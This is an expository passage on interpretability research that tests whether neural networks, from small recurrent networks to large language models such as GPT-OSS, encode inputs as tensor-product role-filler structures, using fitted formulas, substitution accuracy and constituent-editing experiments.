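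They conclude that language models may not accurately distinguish compositional phrases from non-compositional ones. Alternatively, the models may represent an idiom's special meaning, but in a small component that hardly affects the overall similarity. That could also help explain why Andreas found better agreement with older vectors. Those vectors were learned separately for each phrase, so the vector for "nest egg" could reflect how people use the phrase without having to resemble the vectors for "nest" and "egg".

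### Compositionality as compression

TRE gives a good score to a code that carries no information, and it depends on parts and a composition function that the experimenter chooses. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, propose a definition that avoids both problems in principle. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Regular objects have low complexity because a short program can generate them.

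Suppose that the shortest program for a set of representations Z works in two steps. It first lists a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each representation, then applies a function f that turns sentences into vectors, and corrects any remaining errors. The sentences, W, need not be in a human language. They are whatever sequences of symbols compress the representations best. The compositionality of Z is

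$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)} = 1 + \frac{K(p_w) + K(W \mid p_w)}{K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}.$$

The numerator of the second fraction is the length of the description of the language and its sentences, where $p_w$ gives the probability of each sentence. The denominator is the length of the function and the corrections.

For example, suppose the language and sentences take 900 bits and the corrections take none. If f takes 100 bits, because it only has to store a vector for each word and join the vectors together, C is 10. If f is a lookup table of 900 bits, C is 2. If all the representations are the same, no sentences are needed to tell them apart, so the sentences take no bits and C is 1, the minimum. The definition therefore gives low scores to both lookup tables and constant representations. With ten words and three-word sentences, a lookup table needs 1,000 entries, while a function that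 treats each word independently can use just ten.

No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated C exactly for artificial representations whose rules they knew. For other data, they estimated a version with the sentences given in advance, so the experimenter again chooses the parts. They measured description length the way Voita and Titov did for probes.

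In a communication game, the code from ordinary training scored 1, meaning it assigned messages to objects arbitrarily. Codes scored higher when the experimenters periodically reset the networks and trained them on their predecessors' messages. Topographic similarity gave the same ranking. The two measures gave different results for English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese image captions paired with a multilingual model's sentence vectors. The five languages had similar complexity-based scores, but their topographic similarities were close to zero for most of the languages and −0.2 for Japanese. The negative score is probably due more to how the metric measures distances than to Japanese itself. But the complexity-based comparison is also tentative, because it relies on machine translations and on the assumption that all five languages are equally expressive.

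### Baselines and unseen combinations

A small TRE is meaningful only when compared with the TRE of a poor explanation. In the four-picture example, an additive fit to any three pictures is exact whatever their codes, so only the fourth picture tests whether the code is additive. The codes 3, 5 and 6 predict 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 for the blue circle, which is right in the original code and wrong in the changed one.

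Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, divided the TRE for an image's real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones. This adjusts for the fact that some networks' representations are easier to decompose than others, whatever the attributes. Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, used a similar control and also tested unseen combinations. They averaged a model's vectors for all recordings with the same set of sounds, such as speech and traffic, and fitted one vector per sound. They then predicted the averages for combinations left out of the fit.

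For HuBERT, a speech model, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real vectors. Fits to shuffled labels also reached 0.96, and a simple method that reused the vectors of combinations with overlapping labels reached 0.97. For CLAP, a model trained on many kinds of sound together with text, the additive prediction scored only 0.67, but shuffled labels scored 0.27 and the overlap method 0.61. CLAP's result is therefore better evidence of additive structure, despite the lower similarity. The evidence is still modest, because CLAP's prediction error was 0.78 of the size of the vectors, compared with 0.81 for the overlap method.

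Xue and colleagues treated each recording as an unordered set of sounds, so every sound has the same role. Even a perfect fit would therefore not show whether the vectors encode how the sounds are arranged.

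## Replacing a recurrent encoder with a role-filler formula

A formula that assigns different roles to different positions can test for the arrangement of an input's parts as well as the parts themselves. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) fitted such formulas to recurrent networks. They then replaced each network's encoder with the fitted formula and checked whether the decoder still produced the right output.

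In 2012, Monner and Reggia looked for learned role-filler codes in a recurrent network. McCoy and colleagues noted in 2026 that this analysis relied on reasoning specific to one network design. Fitting a formula requires only the inputs and the encoder's vectors for them, so the same procedure works for many kinds of network.

### Fitting and substituting

The fitted model is a tensor product decomposition network (TPDN). Later papers call it a Tensor Product Encoder and call the procedure of fitting and testing it DISCOVER. For lists of digits, the TPDN works as follows.

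1. The experimenter chooses a role scheme and labels every digit in every list with its role.
2. Each digit and each role gets a vector of 20 adjustable numbers.
3. The TPDN takes the outer product of each digit's vector with its role's vector and adds up the results, which gives one table of 20 × 20 numbers.
4. It flattens the table into a list of 400 numbers by writing the rows one after another.
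5. It multiplies this list by an adjustable matrix M to get 60 numbers, the size of the network's own encoding.
6. Training adjusts the digit vectors, the role vectors and M to minimise the squared difference between the result and the encoding that the trained network computed for the same list.

Steps 3 to 5 compute the linearly transformed tensor product introduced earlier, with M as its matrix. So far, the experimenter has minimised a tree reconstruction error with a linear composition function. The new step is to feed the fitted vector to the network's original decoder without further training. Substitution accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the decoder still gives the correct output.

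Substitution accuracy is more informative than the size of the error because a decoder may depend heavily on some differences between vectors and barely on others. Suppose the true encoding of an input is (2, 50) and the decoder's output depends only on whether the first number is above 1. A fitted vector of (2, 40) has a squared error of 100 but leaves the output unchanged, while (0.9, 50) has a squared error of only 1.21 but changes it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* gives a real example from recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists. The fitted formulas accounted for about 94% of the variation in the encodings, yet the decoders gave the correct output 99.97% of the time.

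Smolensky's original encoding did not include the matrix M, but the method fails without it. On a network that reverses lists, no TPDN without M had a substitution accuracy above 0.1%, while the best one with M reached 99%.

The same experiment also varied the length of the role vectors. Accuracy was 99% with role vectors of six numbers, 67% with five, 37% with four and 14% with three. The lists had up to six positions, and six role vectors with fewer than six numbers each cannot be linearly independent, so the drop is expected if the decoder has to separate six roles.

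### Six role schemes

The table shows the roles that six schemes give to the digits of the list 3116.

| Role scheme | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | between edge and 1 | between 3 and 1 | between 1 and 6 | between 1 and edge |
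| Tree position | L | RLL | RLR | RR |
| Bag of words | same | same | same | same |

The letters in the tree scheme are directions from the root, so RLL means right, then left, then left. A list of digits has no natural tree, so McCoy and colleagues used an arbitrary rule. The rule repeatedly joins the smallest digit, other than the last, to its right-hand neighbour and gives the combined unit that neighbour's value. For 3116, the result is [3 [[1 1] 6]].

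*Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) treats a neighbour role as a structure whose vector is built from simpler parts. A TPDN instead learns a separate vector for every pair of neighbours. The number of pairs is manageable for ten digits but not for the vocabulary of English, so the experiments on sentences left out neighbour roles.

### Networks that copy digits

The first experiments used autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on lists of one to six digits. McCoy and colleagues trained five copies of each of three designs. The one-way network reads and writes the list from left to right. The two-way network has one half that works from left to right and another that works from right to left. The tree network combines the digits in the order given by a tree. McCoy and colleagues expected each design to use roles that matched the way it processes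 the list.

The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The second column is the network's accuracy with its own encoder, and the others are substitution accuracies.

| Network | Own encoder | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 99.9 | 87.1 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 0.1 |
| Two-way | 83.4 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
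| Tree | 98.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 95.8 | 0.9 |

As predicted, only tree roles fitted the tree network. The one-way network mostly encodes positions from the left, but a formula using only left-to-right roles fails on about an eighth of the lists.

A formula with bidirectional roles can succeed even if the network does not record both positions for every digit, because a richer role scheme can imitate a simpler one. For instance, if "2nd and 3rd from end" and "2nd and 4th from end" have the same vector, the formula cannot distinguish them. A bidirectional formula can reduce to a left-to-right one in this way. McCoy and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that finding the network's actual scheme would require simplifying a successful formula until any further cut reduced its accuracy. They did not attempt this, because they wanted to know whether any tensor product formula fits.

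More roles also mean more adjustable numbers, which might help some schemes, but this can't explain all the differences between them. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have six roles each and gave very different results. In the 2026 experiments on lists of letters, bidirectional roles always beat neighbour roles on tasks that depend on order, even though there were only 21 bidirectional roles and 729 neighbour roles.

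The formula can also fit well when the encoder has no common rule for combining digits with positions. The vectors in a TPDN can be large enough for M to map every digit-position pair to its own unrelated code. The 2026 paper confirmed this by showing a good fit to an encoder built from a random vector for each pair. Only a test on unseen pairs can rule out this possibility.

No scheme fitted the two-way network. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may use roles they did not try, another kind of code, or no reliable code for order. Experiments that mixed the two designs point to the decoder as the cause. With a two-way encoder and a one-way decoder, bidirectional roles reached 92.1%. With a one-way encoder and a two-way decoder, no scheme exceeded 40.0%, yet the network copied 94.9% of lists correctly. It must therefore encode order somehow, so the lack of a reliable code for order cannot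 explain its poor fit.

The results also depended on the task. When the one-way network learned to reverse lists, right-to-left roles reached 99% and left-to-right roles fell to 6%. When the task was to take digits alternately from the two ends, turning 436513 into 433165, bidirectional roles reached 99%, left-to-right roles 27% and right-to-left roles 18%. For sorting digits into ascending order, which does not depend on their original order, the bag of words reached 89% and the best scheme only 92%. These networks apparently encode order when their task requires it and largely discard it otherwise.

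### Sentence encoders from the same period

McCoy and colleagues also fitted TPDNs to four existing models that turn an English sentence into one vector. InferSent is a two-way recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. SPINN was trained on the same task but combines words along a syntactic tree. The Stanford sentiment model also uses a tree, and was trained to rate the sentiment of film reviews. Skip-thought is a recurrent network trained to predict the sentences before and after a given one.

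These models have no decoder to turn a vector back into a sentence, so the experimenters trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors and measured how often a classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vector. Structured roles did no better than a bag of words on sentiment, paraphrase and similarity. They sometimes helped on inference, as these agreement rates (in per cent) show.

| Encoder | Left-to-right | Bidirectional | Tree | Bag of words |
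|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 77 | 77 | 77 | 71 |
| Skip-thought | 37 | 36 | 36 | 37 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 48 | 49 | 67 | 49 |
| SPINN | 72 | 73 | 76 | 58 |

McCoy and colleagues call the improvements modest and suggest that the encoders use a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure. That description suits InferSent, but tree roles improved agreement by 18 percentage points for both tree-based models. No scheme worked for Skip-thought, whose agreement rates were close to the one in three expected from guessing.

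Agreement between classifiers can also miss structure that a vector contains, because a classifier may be able to judge sentiment without using word order. A second test avoided classifiers by using sums of sentence vectors, such as

$$\text{I see now} - \text{I see} = \text{you know now} - \text{you know}.$$

Both sides reduce to "now" in third place with left-to-right roles, but not with right-to-left roles, because "see" is last in "I see" and second from the end in "I see now". In all four encoders, the equations predicted by bidirectional roles held more closely than those predicted by a bag of words. The vectors therefore contain some information about order, even though the classifiers made little use of it.

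The likely reason is that the encoder was trained on the inference task, which requires little information about word order. Another team's model did well on that task while ignoring word order entirely. The network that sorted digits could also do its task without representing much about order.

### Learning the roles

All these schemes came from the experimenters, so a poor fit might only mean that they had not thought of the right one. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced a model called ROLE that learns the scheme as well as the vectors. A small recurrent network reads the input and gives each word a set of weights over 50 possible roles. The role vector for word t is the weighted average

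$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{50} a_{tk}\, v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the vector of role k and the weights $a_{tk}$ add up to 1. The rest of the model is a TPDN.

Training also includes a penalty that pushes each word towards a single role. One part sums a(1 − a) over the weights a, so two weights of 0.5 add 0.5 to the penalty, while weights of 1 and 0 add nothing. Another part increases the penalty when two words in the same input share a role.

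Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands. The network translates each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump, and "jump left after walk twice" becomes two steps, a left turn and a jump. On the standard version of the task, where the test commands resemble the training ones, the network translated 98.47% of the test commands correctly.

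With ROLE in place of the encoder, substitution accuracy was 94.83%. The best hand-made scheme, neighbour roles, reached 44.00%. Bidirectional roles reached 10.72%, and the others were all below 7%.

The comparison is not quite fair, because ROLE can give a word a mixture of roles. Using only each word's highest-weighted role reduced accuracy to 81.71%. But when Soulos and colleagues fitted an ordinary TPDN to those single roles, accuracy recovered to 92.44%. This figure is the better evidence for distinct roles, because each word has exactly one role, as in the hand-made schemes.

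ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. It gives "jump left after walk twice" the following ones:

| jump | left | after | walk | twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8 | 17 | 4 | 46 |

The role numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern is interpretable. Role 30 belongs only to the word "and". Role 17 occurs only in commands with "after" and usually belongs to that word. The decoder could therefore use these roles to distinguish single commands, commands joined by "and", and commands joined by "after". It must reverse the order of the two parts in the last type. In commands with "after", role 8 marks the last word before "after", and role 46 marks the last word of the whole command. These positions are useful because "twice" and "thrice" always come at the end of their part.

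Soulos and colleagues wrote a rule with 47 conditions that predicts the roles from the words. It matched every role that ROLE assigned in 20,642 of 20,910 commands, or 98.7%. They developed the rule from the training commands alone, but it worked equally well on the test commands. If the roles had been completely irregular, the rule could have needed a separate condition for each of the 151,688 words in the data.

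The roles are still less regular than those a linguist would define. Role 46 marks the last word in a command with "after", but it can mark the first word in a command with "and". When "opposite" takes role 17, "after" may get role 43 instead. Some roles therefore indicate more about the whole command than about a word's position. Networks trained on SCAN often fail on commands unlike those in their training data, and Soulos and colleagues suggest that such a complicated scheme might be part of the reason. The scheme does affect the decoder's output, since editing single role-filler pairs usually changed it as predicted.

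ROLE made less difference for the four sentence encoders. On InferSent, ROLE's mean squared error was only about 7% lower than that of a bag of words. Left-to-right roles had almost twice the error of a bag of words, even though a left-to-right formula can reproduce a bag of words by giving every position the same vector. The fitting procedure must have failed to find that solution or overfitted the training sentences. A structured scheme can therefore do badly for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

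Soulos and colleagues also describe an early application to a transformer, in which Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) fitted TPDNs to the vector of BERT's summary token. Tree positions fitted better than the other hand-made role schemes, including left-to-right and right-to-left roles. This result ranks the schemes but does not show how much of BERT's behaviour would stay the same if a TPDN's output replaced that vector.

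### How the network arrives at the encoding

A TPDN computes an encoding in one step from all the role-filler pairs, whereas a recurrent network builds it up one item at a time with non-linear operations. A close fit shows that the two methods produce similar vectors, but not that the network multiplies fillers by roles. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues compared their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

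A good fit does not show that the code is specifically a tensor product. For the list-reversing network, McCoy and colleagues also tried multiplying the filler and role vectors element by element, which gives a vector instead of a table. With vectors of 60 numbers, bidirectional roles reached 99.3% this way, compared with 99.6% for the tensor product. The 2026 paper points out that this and other common binding methods are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map, so a successful TPDN does not show which method the network uses.

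Right-to-left roles show why the process matters. As a network reads Q M Z, the letter Q is at first the last item, then the second from the end, and then the third. Its role changes with every new letter. If T is the current table of bindings, one possible update is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T S + f_{\text{new}} \otimes r_{\text{last}},$$

where the matrix S turns the vector for "last" into the one for "second from the end", and so on. A single multiplication would then update the roles of all the earlier letters at once. But a TPDN fitted to complete lists would succeed whether the network used this update or a completely different one.

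Soulos and colleagues proposed fitting the formula to partial inputs, such as "jump right" before the network reads "twice", and studying how the bindings change with the next word. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues still listed how networks produce these structures as future work.

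## Rebuilding the internal states of large language models

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the fit-and-substitute procedure from recurrent networks to transformers, including language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They started with small networks that manipulate lists of letters, because they could be sure what information that task required.

### Letter lists in four kinds of network

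Each small network received one to six capital letters and had to copy, reverse, or interleave them (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). The four designs were a recurrent network, a standard transformer, a transformer whose decoder receives only one of the encoder's vectors, and a multi-layer perceptron, which passes the whole list at once through a fixed series of layers. Ten copies of each design learned each task almost perfectly.

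Bidirectional roles, which give each letter's position from both ends, fitted every combination of design and task. Average substitution accuracy was 97.3% for the single-vector transformers that reversed lists and above 99% in the other eleven cases. The bag of words failed in every case. The standard transformer's result is the least informative about binding, because the formula had to put only one letter and its role into each vector.

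The 21 bidirectional roles did better than the 729 neighbour roles in all twelve cases, so the number of roles does not explain the good fit. That comparison is slightly unfair because neighbour roles cannot distinguish A A B A A A from A A A B A A. Comparing the two one-directional schemes avoids this problem, because each uses six roles and identifies every list uniquely. Their scores still often differed widely.

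The formula also fits some networks better than others. When the task was sorting letters alphabetically, even the best scheme averaged only 87.1% for standard transformers and 93.5% for recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may have only a rough role-filler structure, or may use roles that nobody tried. The 2026 experiments left out the two-way recurrent network, which no scheme had fitted in 2018.

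### Unpacking the vector at a full stop

For large language models, McCoy and colleagues first examined the vector at the full stop, the earliest token that can combine information from the whole sentence. They used seven models whose weights are public, among them Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and took vectors from five layers of each. The texts were of three kinds:

- lists of three to five different nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness"
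- subject-verb-object sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet"
- complex sentences with varied grammar, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer"

Substitution requires a decoder, but a language model has no component that turns a full-stop vector back into the sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained unpacking decoders, six-layer transformers that take the vector and generate the text before the full stop. An output counted as correct only if every word was right. The decoders scored 100% on the subject-verb-object sentences at every layer of every model, typically above 85% on lists, and typically above 50% on complex sentences. The full-stop vectors therefore hold a good deal of the preceding text, including its word order.

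Next, the experimenters fitted TPDNs to the same full-stop vectors and passed the TPDNs' output vectors to the unpacking decoders, which had not been trained on fitted vectors. With one role each for subject, verb and object, accuracy on the simple sentences was again 100%. On lists, vectors fitted with 12 bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real ones. A scheme that used the preceding word as the role did much worse, although it had 301 roles and contained enough information to reconstruct every list, since no list repeated a noun.

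The formula can achieve a perfect unpacking score without accounting for the whole vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports fitting the formula to final-layer full-stop vectors for similar sentences, such as "the actor will see the chef". The formula accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-OSS, 71% in Qwen3-8B and 64% in OLMo-2-13B, compared with 90% to 94% in three text-embedding models. One suggested reason is that training does not explicitly optimise a language model's full-stop vector to represent the sentence.

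Only the subject, verb and object vary between the sentences, so whatever the formula misses must depend on combinations of these words, unless the fitting failed to find the best sum. For instance, the vector might encode what is likely to happen next when a doctor visits a judge, which no sum of separate contributions from "doctor", "visits" and "judge" would capture. The unpacking decoder does not need such information, because it only has to identify the three words.

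### Word order or syntax

In the simple sentences, the subject is always the second word, so subject roles and positional roles are equivalent. The complex sentences separate them. In the example above, the bidirectional role of "runner" is third from the start and tenth from the end. Its syntactic role is the path from the word to the root of the dependency tree, which here means "subject of the main verb". The syntactic role of "polite" is "adjective of the subject of the main verb".

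Bidirectional roles fitted the full-stop vectors substantially better than syntactic roles in all seven models. This might only be because the unpacking decoder's task was to write the words in order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to turn the same fitted vectors into a syntactic tree of the sentence, written either as nested phrases or as labelled dependencies. Bidirectional roles still did best. The most likely explanation is that the full-stop vector mainly records the sequence of words, and that a decoder trained to produce trees learns to do the parsing itself.

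Language models can still represent more than word order. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of sentences in which each participant was the agent and the patient equally often, and came first and second equally often in each role. Linear probes on three recent models identified the role almost perfectly from the vector at either the participant's own token or the end of the sentence. The two results are compatible because a probe needs only one usable direction in the vector, whereas a role scheme has to account for every word.

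The near-perfect scores also differ from those of Denning and colleagues, whose classifiers did poorly on sentence vectors. Dawlah and colleagues used newer models, but their test was also easier because they withheld pairs of participants from the probe's training, whereas Denning and colleagues withheld whole grammatical constructions.

### When the fitted vector works better than the original

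On complex sentences, the unpacking decoders often made far fewer mistakes with vectors from the fitted bidirectional formula than with the language model's own vectors. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the model's. This is surprising because the decoder had trained only on the model's vectors.

McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the real vectors follow a role-filler pattern only approximately. The decoder learns to rely on the pattern, and deviations from it cause errors. The TPDN reproduces the pattern without the deviations.

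For example, suppose a decoder outputs "runner" if a certain number is positive and "sailor" if it is negative. In three sentences where the right word is "runner", the real vectors give 1.4, 0.9 and −0.2, so the decoder gets the third one wrong. A formula that minimises squared error while giving "runner" the same contribution every time will use the average, 0.7, and the decoder will then get all three right.

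The result supports the claim that the pattern is in GPT-OSS's own vectors, because a decoder that relied on something outside the formula should have done worse with the TPDN's fitted vectors. The 71% is the better guide to how much of the sentence GPT-OSS's vector contains, though a better decoder might extract more. The 96% does not measure this, because the TPDN computes its vector from the correct words in their correct positions and can therefore restore a word that GPT-OSS's vector records too faintly to recover.

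It is also unclear whether the deviations are noise. Information that depends on combinations of words would count as a deviation too, since the formula has no term for it. McCoy and colleagues leave open the possibility that deviations from the symbolic pattern are useful to the network.

### Running GPT-OSS on fitted vectors

The unpacking decoders are separate networks that the experimenters trained. Their success shows that role-filler structure is present in the full-stop vectors, but not that the language models use it. To test for use, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS itself produce the answers, in six tasks:

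- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, where the model picks the conclusion that follows from two premises (from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", it should conclude "No gamblers are polite agents")
- short Python programs, where it predicts the result of applying one of two functions to one of two lists
- three conversions of English sentences: from active to passive, from past to present tense, and from statement to question

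Each prompt began with instructions and at least one worked example, followed by a new input. A token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the vectors for the opening part are the same in every prompt, and the experimenters left them unchanged. They replaced the vectors for all later prompt tokens, in all 25 layers they analysed, with the output of fitted TPDNs. GPT-OSS then generated its answer as usual. If they had replaced the vectors in only some of these layers, GPT-OSS could have used the original vectors for the input in the others.

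The experiment also had to specify what each token's vector contains. The vector for "helped" might encode only "helped", or it might also encode the words before it. Five role schemes make the following assumptions about that vector when GPT-OSS has to turn "The spy helped the poet" into a passive sentence.

| Role scheme | Contents of the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | "The", "spy" and "helped", all in the same role |
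| Bidirectional (self) | "helped" as third word and last so far |
| Bidirectional (all) | "The" as first and third from last, "spy" as second and second from last, "helped" as third and last |
| Task-specific (self) | "helped" as verb |
| Task-specific (all) | "The" as subject's article relative to the verb, "spy" as subject noun relative to the verb, "helped" as verb relative to itself |

The last scheme combines the grammatical position of the earlier word with that of the current one, so at "poet", the role of "spy" becomes "subject noun relative to the object noun". McCoy and colleagues explain why with the sentence "The tall poet helped the spy". "Tall" describes the poet and not the spy, so it should affect the vectors for the two nouns differently.

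Task-specific roles differ by domain. A role can be "second letter in the list y" in the Python task or "quantifier in the third candidate conclusion" in a syllogism. In arithmetic, the role of a digit includes its place in the expression, whether it is negative, and which operators come before it.

Task-specific (all) gave the best results on all six tasks. GPT-OSS answered almost as accurately with these fitted vectors as with its own. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic, possibly because a sum of separate contributions cannot include anything that depends jointly on two numbers, such as their product.

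The "self" schemes did worse, even though a program could solve every task from a list of the words and their task-specific roles. GPT-OSS evidently relies on vectors that combine a token with its context.

These scores measure how often the model answered correctly, so they don't show whether it gave the same answers with fitted vectors as with its own. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right with its own vectors, and it could get a similar score with fitted vectors while failing on different ones.

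### What the supplied roles contribute

In five of the six tasks, the winning scheme also had more roles than its positional rival, as these counts show.

| Task | Bidirectional (all) | Task-specific (all) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 94 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | 1,956 | 1,772 |
| Python programs | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Active to passive | 993 | 1,130 |
| Past to present | 993 | 1,130 |
| Statement to question | 1,038 | 1,283 |

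The task-specific scheme did best on syllogisms even though it had fewer roles. In the Python task, the task-specific (self) scheme has only 99 roles and still did slightly better than bidirectional (all), which has 1,329. The number of roles therefore cannot explain all the results, but it could still explain the task-specific scheme's small lead in the three language tasks. For two of these, McCoy and colleagues rely instead on edits that move an adjective within a sentence. These edits worked much better when they matched the sentence's grammar than when they matched only word order.

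If GPT-OSS does use syntactic roles in these tasks, that need not conflict with the results for full stops. The sentence tasks require the model to find subjects and objects, and the formula has to reproduce the vectors for all the words. In the full-stop experiment, the model only had to read the sentence.

A more serious concern is that the experimenters wrote the rules that assign the roles. GPT-OSS has to infer that "spy" is the subject, but the TPDN receives this as a label. The labels might therefore replace part of the computation that GPT-OSS performs.

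The fitting procedure limits this because it trains the TPDN only to match GPT-OSS's vectors, not to produce correct answers. If GPT-OSS's vectors did not distinguish subjects from objects, the labels would not help predict those vectors, and the fitted vectors would not make the distinction either. But the labels can hide GPT-OSS's occasional mistakes. If GPT-OSS misidentifies the subject in one sentence in twenty, the TPDN will still supply the vector for the correct parse, much as it restored missing words to the unpacking decoders.

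The supplied roles may also contain more distinctions than GPT-OSS makes. McCoy and colleagues used the same role scheme at every layer and acknowledge that different layers may encode different parts of it. They chose not to use a model that learns its own roles, like the one Soulos and colleagues used, because they wanted to test how networks represent structure when that structure was already fairly clear.

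### Tasks with simple rules

McCoy and colleagues point out that a short symbolic program could solve all of these tasks perfectly. They drew the sentences for the conversion tasks from small artificial grammars, used only words that GPT-OSS processes as single tokens, and never repeated a noun, verb or adjective within a sentence. These choices make it easier to tell role schemes apart, but they leave out idioms, vague words and much else that makes ordinary language hard to describe with rules. The results show that GPT-OSS can run on role-filler vectors when the task has a clear role-filler description, but not how much of its processing of ordinary text has that form.

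These results are also hard to compare with the 2018 results for sentence encoders, in which McCoy and colleagues found little sign of robust structure. Today's language models are much larger and learn from far more text, but the tests have also changed. Unlike many of the 2018 classifiers, an unpacking decoder fails if two nouns change places.

Even on these tasks, a successful replacement does not show that GPT-OSS combines words with roles by a common rule. As with the recurrent networks, the formula could fit just as well if "spy" as subject and "spy" as object had unrelated codes.

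## Editing one constituent and predicting unseen pairs

A formula that can replace a whole hidden state also predicts what happens when one part of the state changes. If the state for the list Q M Z is a sum with one term per letter, then removing the term for Z and adding the term for U should make the network behave as if the list were Q M U. Soulos and colleagues introduced this test and called it constituent surgery.

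### Subtracting one pair and adding another

Let TPR(3rd:Z) be the vector $W(f_Z \otimes r_{3rd})$ that the fitted formula gives to Z in third place. The experimenter computes

$$\text{state}(Q,M,Z) - \text{TPR}(\text{3rd}:Z) + \text{TPR}(\text{3rd}:U)$$

and passes the result to the rest of the network, which should then treat it like state(Q,M,U).

The tables from the worked example show the arithmetic. To change the subject of "cats chase dogs" to "dogs", one subtracts "cats" as subject and adds "dogs" as subject:

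$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unbinding now returns (3, 1), the vector for "dogs", for both roles. Only the first column changes here, but in a real network the matrix W mixes the numbers, so an edit typically changes every number in the state. The method does not require particular units to store the subject.

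Surgery is in one respect a harder test than replacing the whole state. A real state equals the formula's vector plus a remainder, which surgery keeps and full replacement discards. If the remainder for Q M Z also encodes Z as the third letter, the edited state contains conflicting information, and the decoder may still output Z.

McCoy and colleagues contrast surgery with two common ways of intervening on a network. Patching copies part of the network's state for one input into its state for another. Steering adds a vector computed from other inputs, for instance by averaging the network's states for texts that share some property. Both methods use the network's states for particular examples. In surgery, the vectors come from the fitted formula, so the experimenter can make the edit without running the network on Q M U.

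The formula's training also differs from that of distributed alignment search, which adjusts its rotation to make interventions succeed. The formula is trained only to match the network's vectors, so its edits are less likely to succeed through routes that the network does not normally use.

### Chains of edits in recurrent networks

Soulos and colleagues first tried editing encodings in the recurrent network that translates SCAN commands into actions, using the roles that their ROLE model had learned. One edit replaced "opposite" with "around" in the encoding of "jump opposite left". The output should change from two left turns and a jump to four repetitions of a left turn followed by a jump.

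They also made several edits in a row to the same vector. One chain began with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice":

| Edit | Role | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| run → look | 11 | Both runs become looks |
| jump → walk | 10 | All three jumps become walks |
| left → right | 36 | The turn before each look is now to the right |
| twice → thrice | 8 | The turn and look occur three times instead of twice |
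| opposite → around | 17 | Each pair of right turns and a walk becomes four rounds of one right turn and a walk |

The decoder gave the correct output after every edit, although the sequence grew from 13 actions to 30. Each edit started from the vector produced by the previous one, so errors could have built up along the chain. Soulos and colleagues report high accuracy even for long chains, with a standard deviation below 1% across three runs.

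They swapped only words that can always replace each other grammatically, and never replaced "and" or "after", because those words affect the roles of many others. If an edit changed another word's role according to their 47-condition rule, they updated that word's term too, so the edited vector's consistency depended partly on the rule.

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues made similar edits to their letter-list networks, with near-perfect accuracy. They left out the standard transformer because an edit there would have overwritten a whole vector. They also edited the full-stop vectors of the seven language models, changing one word in a five-word list or one noun in a two-clause sentence. The unpacking decoders then produced the edited text almost as accurately as they had reproduced the originals from unedited vectors.

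### Changing fillers and roles in GPT-OSS

An edit to GPT-OSS involves many more vectors. Under the role scheme that worked best, every token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", the experimenters must therefore edit the vectors for the five tokens from "spy" to the full stop. With 25 layers, that is 125 vectors, not counting the formatting tokens that follow. The first "The" comes before "spy", so its vector stays the same. The term to subtract also differs from token to token, because the role of "spy" depends on which token's vector contains it.

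McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each. The average accuracy was 90.3%. These are the kinds they describe in most detail:

| Edit | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | Filler | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | Filler | 99% |
| Change how often a function repeats a list | Filler | 100% |
| Change which function the program calls | Filler | 95% |
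| Change which list the function receives | Filler | 96% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | Role | 97.8% |
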